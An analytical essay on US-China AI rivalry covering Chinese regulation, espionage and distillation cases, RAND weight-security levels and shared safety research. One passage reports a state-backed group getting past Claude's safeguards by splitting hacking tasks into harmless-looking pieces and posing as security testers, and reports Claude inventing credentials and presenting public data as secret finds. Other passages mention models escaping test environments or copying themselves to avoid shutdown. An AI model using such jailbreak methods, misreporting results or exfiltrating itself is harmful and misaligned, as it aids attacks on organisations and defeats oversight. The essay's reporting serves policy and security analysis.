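China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023, though when Sacks asked whether China would burden its companies as Biden had, he answered "Obviously not". Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment. Once companies knew what documents to submit, most leading models passed within weeks, and by March 2025 China had registered 346 generative AI services.

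In 2023 Chinese developers had to pass a compulsory check before releasing a model to the public, while American developers mostly made voluntary promises, so American companies were not competing with an unregulated industry. But the Chinese check largely covers the content a model produces for the public, including on politics. A model could pass it and still help someone break into a power company. The check is therefore weak evidence of how well Chinese developers guard against catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

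The evidence on how careful developers are is worse for China than for the United States. Few leading Chinese developers publish safety test results, and CAISI found a DeepSeek model far easier to misuse than American ones. Some Chinese companies may test more than they publish, since they send security assessments to the regulator. But unpublished tests would not help Anthropic or anyone else who needs evidence that a Chinese competitor is being careful.

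Safety testing also costs small developers more relative to their spending. By Denain and Wu's figures, Alexander's $25 million for testing would equal 18% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year and 12% of what Z.ai spent. Lower Chinese salaries would reduce the cost, but even METR's budget of $5 million would equal 2–4% of that spending. If both countries required the same tests, the smaller Chinese companies would probably be set back more than OpenAI. The argument that safety rules help China assumes that only American companies have to follow them.

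### Rivals at home and rivals abroad

Showing that companies respond to competition is much easier than showing that they respond to Chinese competition. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone knows how capable the teams are, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is of the second-placed team. For an American company, that team is usually another American company. In CAISI's private programming test, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were almost level, while Z.ai's scored about half as much. Competition from Anthropic would therefore give OpenAI a reason to hurry even without Chinese competitors.

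A company's stated reasons are weak evidence that rivalry with China made it less careful, because a company looks better if it says a rival left it no choice. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews between the release of GPT-4 in 2023 and April 2025. Chinese models improved enormously in those two years, but so did Anthropic's and Google's, so the timing doesn't show whether Chinese competition was the cause.

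In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same Chinese competitors, but only one of them paused some of its work. The Trump administration repealed safety rules in January 2025 but forced a company to withdraw models in June 2026, when Chinese developers were at least as close behind as they had been in 2025. Pressure from China alone can't explain the difference between the two companies or the change in the administration's actions, but it may still make everyone less careful than they would otherwise be.

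The effect of rivalry with China is easier to see in politics than in laboratories. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. A federal law could make all the American companies slow down together, but one of the main arguments against such a law is that "China will win". Rivalry with China may therefore matter most because it prevents a law that would slow the race between American companies. This is an inference, since the companies would lobby against many rules anyway and might succeed without mentioning China.

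Internal records could provide better evidence. If several American companies cut their testing time soon after a strong Chinese release, in a month when no American competitor had launched anything new, it would be hard to attribute the cuts to domestic rivalry alone.

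## Spying, theft and copying between the rivals

American companies' lead depends partly on how much of their work Chinese developers can take, no matter how fast or carefully the companies work. Some ways of taking it are crimes, some only break a company's terms of use, and some, such as hiring a rival's engineers, are usually legal. The public evidence is strongest for chip smuggling and the copying of models' answers, and weakest for the theft of a frontier model's weights, which would be the most serious loss.

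### What a rival can take

| What it takes | What it gains | What it still lacks | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A complete model to run and alter | The method for building the next one, and chips to serve many users | Until better models come out |
| Algorithms and trade secrets | Savings on every later model | Chips, data and the skill to apply the method | Months for an idea others would soon find, years for complex engineering |
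| Model outputs | Some of the model's abilities, cheaply | Whatever the answers don't reveal | Until the next model, which needs fresh access |
| Chips | Compute for training, experiments and users | Ideas about how to use it | A few years |
| People | Know-how that nobody has written down | What the old employer discovers later | Fades as the field moves on |

Stealing the weights of the best American model would let China catch up immediately, but only temporarily. Suppose the American lead is seven months and Chinese spies copy the best model in January. Chinese developers would have matched that model by August anyway, so the theft saves them seven months at most. It would help them more if the spies took an unreleased model, or if Chinese researchers used the stolen model to speed up their own research.

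A stolen method can be more useful than a stolen model. A method that halves the compute needed for training is as useful as doubling the number of chips used for it, and it can be reused on the next model. That would matter a lot to a country with roughly a tenth of its rival's compute.

None of the cases described below involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because successful spies would keep it secret and the company might never notice. Weights have leaked in other ways. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly online.

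The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of employees' discussions about its technology. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual and did not tell the FBI. Aschenbrenner, who worked there at the time, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from the Chinese government.

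### The Google engineer

In the best-documented theft, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he was meanwhile discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and he later founded one of his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

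The documents described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as a single supercomputer. Such engineering takes years to develop and does not go out of date when a new model appears. It could be especially useful in China, where developers often have to rely on large numbers of weaker chips. The prosecutors described plans and sales pitches but did not describe a working supercomputer.

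In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew he would.

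Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government talent scheme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure to an international level. But applying for a state grant does not amount to working for the state. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

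Ding's theft convictions stand, though he is appealing. Each carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one year less a day, with two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

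The January verdict is therefore no longer proof that Beijing stole Google's secrets. The case does show that an ordinary employee could copy some of Google's most valuable engineering for almost a year, and that he expected to find Chinese investors for it.

### How distillation works

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a stronger model's abilities without breaking into anyone's systems. The developer writes thousands of questions in an area where its own model is weak, sends them to the stronger model and collects the answers. It discards the bad answers, for instance by running any code they contain to see whether it works. Then it trains its own model, the "student", to give answers like those that remain.

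A language model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then choosing one. After "The capital of Australia is", a strong model might give "Canberra" 97% and "Sydney" 2%. Someone who holds the model's weights can see all these probabilities and train another model, the student, to match them. A customer usually sees only the chosen word, so training reduces the student's error on that word, measured as −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the student gave it. If training raises the student's probability for "Canberra" from 40% to 90%, the error falls from 0.92 to 0.11. Over millions of words, the student learns to write like the stronger model and, to some extent, to solve problems like it.

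Answers that include the model's reasoning are the most valuable because they train the student to reach a result as well as to state it. A developer can also have the stronger model grade the student's attempts and use the grades as rewards in training.

Distillation is not theft of weights, because the student model ends up with weights of its own. The student learns only what the stronger model's answers contain. The stronger model's owner can cut off access to it, but could not do so if someone had a copy of the weights. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. American companies object to unauthorised distillation, in which a competitor hides its identity to get round rules on who may use a model and for what.

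### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. In June it made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by SCSP, a Washington think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, compiles the figures. For comparison, DeepSeek has said that it trained the smaller versions of its R1 model on about 800,000 examples, mostly from R1 itself.

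| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Compared with DeepSeek's 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 36 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 16 times |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 4 times |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | One-fifth |

Exchanges outnumber the training examples they produce, because one programming task can take dozens of exchanges and developers discard many answers. The larger totals are still big enough to matter. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release, which suggests an organised operation.

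The figures are Anthropic's own, and SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants Washington to act against distillation. But it can count only the activity it detects on its own service, so the true totals could be higher. The Alibaba campaign lasted about 45 days and used almost 25,000 accounts, averaging roughly 26 exchanges per account per day, which is less than many ordinary programmers use Claude.

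The US government went further on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies often used intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", that hide where a request comes from. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work.

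The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. In American intelligence assessments, "likely" normally means a probability of 55% to 80%. Beijing could have known about the campaigns without ordering them.

### Checking the dates

Part of the agencies' case against DeepSeek can't be right as written. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the 12 came out after that, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August.

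The agencies date the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but three of the listed models came out later. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek revised R1 in May 2025 and updated V3 several times that year, but that would not resolve the conflict in dates.

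These errors matter because the original R1 is the model that alarmed Washington. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time to help train it, but neither was designed to reason at length, which was R1's main strength. OpenAI's o1, the obvious model to copy for that purpose, is not on the list. The agencies' list therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek distilled American models for the first R1, though DeepSeek may have done so, and OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of this.

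The agencies' list for Moonshot has a different flaw. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use, so learning from it requires no deception. The agencies may well have better evidence that they cannot publish. But mixing up dates and listing an open model beside closed ones gives readers less reason to trust the claims that outsiders can't check.

Beijing rejected all the US claims the next day. The foreign ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", and its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said China's progress came from technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The denial did not address the specific accounts, dates or models. Four of the accused companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

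### How much distillation explains

Nobody outside the Chinese companies has measured how much of their progress comes from distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee and the three agencies attribute much of it to American models, whereas Luong gives more credit to Chinese developers' own work. SCSP wants stronger action against distillation, but it also recognises real Chinese engineering gains and says that test scores alone cannot show how much progress came from each.

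On SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's index, the best American model was about 26 points ahead of the best Chinese one in September 2023 and only about three ahead in January 2025. Most of that narrowing came before late 2024, the earliest date the agencies give for the campaigns. The gap widened to about nine points during 2025, while the campaigns were growing. It narrowed to five in 2026, when SCSP compares Claude Fable 5 with Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5's output to train K3.

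So distillation is unlikely to explain how China first got close, unless it began well before anyone has publicly alleged. But it could partly explain how China has stayed close since. American models improved very quickly in 2025, and without distillation the gap might have widened further.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better on public tests than on CAISI's private one, which is consistent with copying. A model trained on another model's answers would tend to do best on familiar kinds of question. But training a model specifically for the public tests would produce the same pattern.

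A Chinese company could determine how much distillation helps by training the same model with and without answers from American models, but it has little reason to publish the results. A weaker test is possible after an American company blocks a large distillation campaign. If the accused developer's next model improves as much as usual, distillation was probably not central to its progress.

The argument about cost is stronger. The agencies call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. DeepSeek said at the time that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Anyone who used it to argue that frontier AI had become cheap was misreading it, whether or not DeepSeek copied anything.

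### Nvidia and Megaspeed

The most prominent espionage allegation of 2026 concerns chips. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang, a Chinese executive at the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, was passing information to Beijing. Megaspeed was an Nvidia customer, and she had a personal relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to whom she is not related. China's foreign ministry called the report "groundless speculation", according to AFP's *China Rejects Claims of Spying on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

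American officials say they began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, long before the scandal, and carried out an in-person check in Singapore in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They suspect that the company bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and passed them on to Chinese customers. Megaspeed says it cooperated with inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

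Jensen Huang acknowledged the relationship and resigned on 12 November. The board first turned down his offer to return, then reinstated him on 23 November after Trump had called for his reinstatement. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Trump also said that Attorney General Todd Blanche had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang.

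On the same day, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, its parent company and its subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand on a trade blacklist that bars them from buying advanced chips. When reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office, they found locked doors and no staff, and neighbours had seen nobody come or go for months, according to AFP's *Megaspeed* (2026).

On 1 December, members of two House committees questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors for 12 hours. He said he had not believed that Alice Huang was a spy, and that Nvidia had obeyed export laws and had not knowingly diverted chips to China. But he repeatedly answered that he did not know or could not recall, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him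 of "willful blindness" to the risks.

The fullest account of the interview comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republicans, who are not neutral. In *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), they wrote that he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why the sales had stopped. They also wrote that, at least once in China, Alice Huang had unmonitored access to a phone and a computer holding sensitive Nvidia information. Jensen Huang told the members that he did not believe he had ever given her confidential information.

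As of early December, the Justice Department was still conducting a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed diverted chips. A separate question, also unresolved, is whether Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. Blanche said in November that his department had reached no conclusion on that. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026) reports that the FBI had assessed that American intelligence does not show her to be an officer or asset of a Chinese service. Xinhua is owned by the Chinese state, so its report needs independent confirmation.

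If Megaspeed did divert chips, the benefit to China is clear, since Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips already make up about a third of the country's AI compute. The value of any information is harder to judge. Nvidia's plans might help Chinese chip designers decide what to build, but would do little to solve their main difficulty, which is manufacturing. Advance knowledge of American export policy could be more useful, because Chinese companies would know when to stockpile.

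The affair has also weakened Nvidia's position in the argument over chip controls. In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to the committee's Republicans, he now does not deny reports of smuggling and calls it a "complex problem". But Nvidia's commercial interest in selling to China is enough to explain its opposition to the controls, and no public evidence shows that a Chinese agent shaped that opposition.

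### Spying done by AI

AI is also becoming a tool for spies. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases.

The hackers got round Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and pretending to be a security company testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

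Hacking used to require many skilled people, which limited how many targets even a large intelligence agency could attack at once. If one operator can supervise several attacks, an agency has enough staff to attack smaller companies too, such as suppliers to the AI laboratories. Anthropic could detect this campaign because the hackers were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer could have watched them or closed their accounts.

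In this case, a Chinese group used an American model against American interests without needing to steal its weights. That complicates the argument for protecting the American lead by keeping models closed.

### What Beijing fears

China also worries about losing secrets. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal how far China had got, or that Washington might have an executive detained and use the case as leverage in negotiations. In 2018 Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at Washington's request.

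Such restrictions keep some knowledge in China, but they reduce what each side learns about the other. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, not knowing a rival's progress makes most races more dangerous. If Chinese researchers can't attend meetings abroad, Americans have fewer chances to find out whether their fears about China are exaggerated.

Beijing is also suspicious of American chips. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume sales of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a "backdoor", a hidden way for outsiders to track or control it. American lawmakers had recently proposed that advanced chips should be able to report their location. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors or remote "kill switches".

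The regulator published no technical evidence with its summons, and it had another reason to discourage purchases, because Beijing wants companies to buy Chinese chips. But the fear has some basis. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, showed that the agency had broken into Huawei's servers and planted surveillance devices in American network equipment being shipped to foreign customers. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers they thought might be diverted to China.

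A chip that reports its location would make smuggling harder, but Chinese security officials have good reason to distrust it. As Washington relies more on tracking to enforce its export controls, the case in Beijing for buying from Huawei becomes more persuasive.

### Leaks and the lasting lead

Copying changes what the United States can gain from going faster, because a leader that pulls further ahead leaves more for its rival to copy. A simple model makes this clearer. Call the progress that American developers now make in a month one step. Let *v* be the American pace in steps a month, *a* the pace of Chinese developers working alone, and *c* the extra progress they make each month for every step they are behind. The gap stops changing when the two countries move at the same pace:

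*v* = *a* + *c* × gap.

At that point the American lead, in months, is the gap divided by the pace:

lead = (1 − *a*/*v*) ÷ *c*.

Suppose the lead is seven months and half of Chinese progress comes from copying. Then *v* is 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 1/14. The lead would settle at these lengths, in months:

| American pace | Copying continues at this rate | Copying is half as easy |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth slower | 5.3 | 10.5 |
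| As now | 7 | 14 |
| One-fifth faster | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| Twice as fast | 10.5 | 21 |

Doubling the American pace adds three and a half months to the lead, while making copying half as easy adds seven. If copying continues at the present rate, the lead cannot exceed 14 months, however fast the US moves.

The one-half figure is an assumption, and the lead would take years to settle at these lengths. Supporters of speed can also point out that each month of lead is a larger advantage when progress is faster. At twice the pace, the United States' lead in capability grows from seven steps to 21. That might be enough for someone who thinks a brief advantage could be decisive. But sprinting adds little time for making AI safe, and the gap shrinks again as soon as the sprint ends.

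Theft of weights would be a bigger shock than anything in the table. It would close a gap of 21 steps as fully as a gap of seven, at least until the next model, and a rival has more reason to attempt it when the gap is larger. A sprint without better security could therefore end with China running a more dangerous model than it would otherwise have had.

In September Bessent dismissed Chinese developers as copying American models through distillation and said they "can never get ahead of us", according to ABC News. He is right that copying alone can't take a country past the one it copies. But a rival that stays close can still run powerful models, and it can move ahead if its own research improves.

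His claim also fits badly with Trump's argument that China would gain most from an American slowdown. If distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, as the three agencies believe, an American pause would slow China too. If it is not, blocking distillation would do little to protect the American lead.

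## What protecting secrets costs in speed, openness and safety research

American companies can make theft harder, but the same measures slow researchers down, limit whom a company can hire and make its models harder for outsiders to examine. How much of this a company should accept depends partly on which spies it needs to stop.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of this use a scale of security levels from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the attackers that a company's defences should usually defeat. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, which lists 38 ways of stealing a model's weights.

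| Level | Attackers | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic limits on access |
| 2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of security |
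| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, except for copies that serve users; protection equal to that for top-secret material; eight layers |

Levels 4 and 5 differ mainly in how badly a state wants the model. The leading states can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year, but can give top priority to only a handful. If the Chinese government came to see superintelligence as decisive, it would probably make stealing an American model one of those priorities.

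In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was "currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. Its experts agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the top ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### How well the laboratories are protected

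In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this is enough to keep out criminals but not skilled government hackers. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3. The difference matters because level 3 is the lowest level that should stop a dishonest employee.

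Anthropic's public record is consistent with the lower rating. In May 2025, days before it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections to a model, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working under a foreign state's control. The earlier standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under such control. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's 2026 policy covers insider threats again and recommends RAND's level 4 to the industry, but the recommendation doesn't show that Anthropic has reached that level itself.

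In 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw, without any state's help, to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used the models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lapse exposed Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned about it from an outside tip, then contained it within 90 minutes and closed off the access route the same day. The contractors did not take any weights.

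In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration promised to help developers protect their work and to draw up standards for high-security data centres. Specialists outside government give more detail in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out 43 controls and aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. The standard starts with buildings, hardware and staff, which companies have to plan years ahead. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's Sella Nevo proposes that the government organise a national sprint towards that level. Even if companies meet the 2028 target, they will release several more generations of models before then.

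### Slower research

RAND expects companies to give up significantly more productivity and convenience at level 4 than at lower levels. A researcher who could once copy a model and test an idea the same afternoon may have to get a colleague's approval, work through a restricted interface and submit any data that leaves the system for review. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable.

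Experts disagree about the drawbacks of protecting secrets, and limits on how fast data can leave a data centre show why. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief would need 23 days to get them out through a connection limited to one megabyte a second. But a service that writes 100 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes a token, has to send out 400 gigabytes daily, so five days of ordinary answers take up as much space as the weights. A strict limit therefore suits an unreleased model much better than one with millions of users.

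Research ideas are harder to protect than weights, because someone can pass on a useful one in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to such ideas. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who obtained seven months' worth of ideas could get the same result with about 45% less compute.

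Their main remedy is to divide research into compartments, so that few people know everything. Level 4 adds limits on foreign travel, checks on publications and social media, and a ban on AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. Level 5 adds a ban on remote work, and even living quarters on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which would be especially hard on AI researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

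Nobody has published a good measure of how much these protections would slow a laboratory. If they cut the pace of research by a tenth, the laboratory would lose 1.2 months of progress a year. That is a serious loss when the lead is four to eight months, but a single theft of weights could shrink the lead by more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts largely agreed that strong protection is needed and that it would be very burdensome, but disagreed about whether the ideas were valuable enough to justify it.

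### Researchers from China

Many of the best AI researchers in America come from China, so screening staff could hinder American research more than most other protections. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top-tier researchers working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China, up from 27% in 2019, and 37% had earned theirs in the United States.

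Most Chinese researchers seem to stay in the United States. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, followed up 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 were still working at one. Strict vetting could exclude many of them. Level 5 for research ideas calls for staff with a government security clearance or an equivalent, and an American clearance normally requires citizenship. Some researchers who studied in China are now American citizens, so the rule would exclude less than the full 38%, but the loss would still be large.

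The Justice Department's China Initiative shows how a campaign against spying can go wrong. The department began it in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade-secret theft. By late 2021, MIT Technology Review had identified 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the main law against those crimes. Many of the others accused academics of hiding ties to Chinese institutions.

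About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. Some cases were still open and some defendants were in China, out of reach, so that share isn't a fair measure of how many were guilty. But several cases against academics failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. The department ended the initiative the following month, saying it had created a harmful perception of bias.

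Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose 75% after the initiative began, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better-funded Chinese laboratories probably explain part of the increase, and most of these scientists did not work on AI. Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country.

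Driving researchers away can give China the knowledge that screening was supposed to protect. A researcher who moves there takes years of know-how, usually legally, and then makes new discoveries in China instead of in America.

The best argument for screening by background is that Chinese security services can threaten relatives in China, which puts even a loyal employee under pressure. But spies can also bribe or blackmail people with no family there. Limits on access and alarms for unusual copying apply to everyone, and would have been a good defence against the Google engineer who copied files for almost a year. They also give honest Chinese researchers much less reason to leave than screening does.

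### Outside testing and published weights

To a security team, an outside safety tester is one more person who could leak secrets. Level 3 software reduces that risk by letting testers question a model without being able to copy it. This access is enough to find out whether a model will help make a weapon, but it is less useful to researchers studying why a model behaves as it does, because they need to examine or alter its internal workings.

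Compartments also create a safety problem, because when no employee can see a whole project, perhaps none can tell that it is dangerous. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers from level 2 upwards. But a company that reviews its staff's publications to protect a training method could also use those reviews to hide an alarming test result.

Secrecy also makes security hard to judge. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that laboratories do not publicly state their security levels and that some model weights were still on researchers' laptops. Keeping weights on laptops would fail RAND's security level 2. Companies have good reason not to publish their weak points, but an outside auditor could confirm a company's security level without describing its defences.

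Open-weight developers, including most of the leading Chinese ones, avoid much of this expense because, as RAND points out, protecting copies of a published model has no value. American companies are protecting their best models' lead of a few months over the ones anyone can download.

China may soon face some of the same drawbacks. In July 2026 its government was considering a national security law against AI theft, and officials met Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to discuss restricting access to their models (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*). If the best Chinese models stop being open, the US government will know less about them. CAISI can examine them thoroughly today because it can download the weights.

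### Which safety findings to share

Each country gains if the other keeps its AI under control, but a finding that makes a model safer can also make it more useful, and some findings reveal how to cause harm.

| Finding | Why both countries gain | What sharing could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of accidents and near misses | Each can look for the same fault | Details of how the model works |
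| Methods for testing dangerous abilities | Each can recognise a dangerous model sooner | Test questions that teach the dangerous skill, or that developers can train for |
| Ways to detect deception by a model | Each is less likely to lose control | Insight into how to improve the model |
| Better ways to make models follow instructions | Fewer unintended actions | A more capable product |
| Ways to protect weights | Criminals find it harder to steal a model | A rival that is harder to spy on |

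Accident reports are the easiest to share, since describing how a model escaped its test environment warns the other side without revealing how to build a stronger model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues also favour work on shared protocols and on ways to verify what developers are doing (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025).

Making models follow instructions is much harder to separate from making them more capable. Safety researchers helped develop training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer rewards the model for giving the kind they prefer. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, an earlier model with more than 100 times as many parameters. The method then helped make ChatGPT a success. If OpenAI had given it to a rival as a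 safety technique, it would also have handed over a large commercial advantage.

Security can itself be a safety measure. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligent system could spread copies of itself over the internet to avoid being switched off. A barrier that stops a thief from copying the weights out of a data centre also makes it harder for the model to copy itself out. A company that doubts China will try to steal its models still has this reason to protect them.

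### Does security buy time or cause alarm?

A company that pauses to make its model safe gains little if a rival steals the model and carries on. Supporters of strong security therefore argue that it makes a pause affordable. Take the earlier example of a seven-month American lead with half of Chinese progress coming from copying, and suppose that American developers stop. Chinese developers still make half a step of progress a month on their own, and they copy one-fourteenth of the remaining gap each month. The lead then lasts

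14 × ln(1 + 7/7) = 9.7 months.

The lead would last 14 months if better security ended all copying, and would disappear at once if spies took the best model on the first day. Fourteen months is the most that security could achieve, because protecting weights does not stop distillation. If this argument is right, well-protected companies will be more willing to delay a model, and Chinese progress will slow when American companies tighten their security.

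The opposite argument is that secrecy increases suspicion and makes a race more likely. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that spying could make any country's advantage short-lived. If Beijing believes this, weak American security reassures it that China could soon obtain whatever America builds, and strong security would remove that reassurance. On this account, each new American secret should lead China to spend, spy and conceal more, and to make more alarmed guesses about what the Americans have.

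China's reaction to Claude Mythos gives the second argument some support. Anthropic restricted the model to selected partners in April 2026, and Beijing's talks about locking down Chinese models followed in July. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that China promoted open AI in public while privately fearing this closed model, which it could not use. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure (*China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, 2026).

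But Anthropic's public description of what Mythos could do gave Chinese officials good reason to fear it. Releasing it to everyone would have given hackers the same abilities and made China less safe. Xi agreed to a channel for AI incidents in the same month as Chen's article, so the alarm did not prevent cooperation and may have encouraged it.

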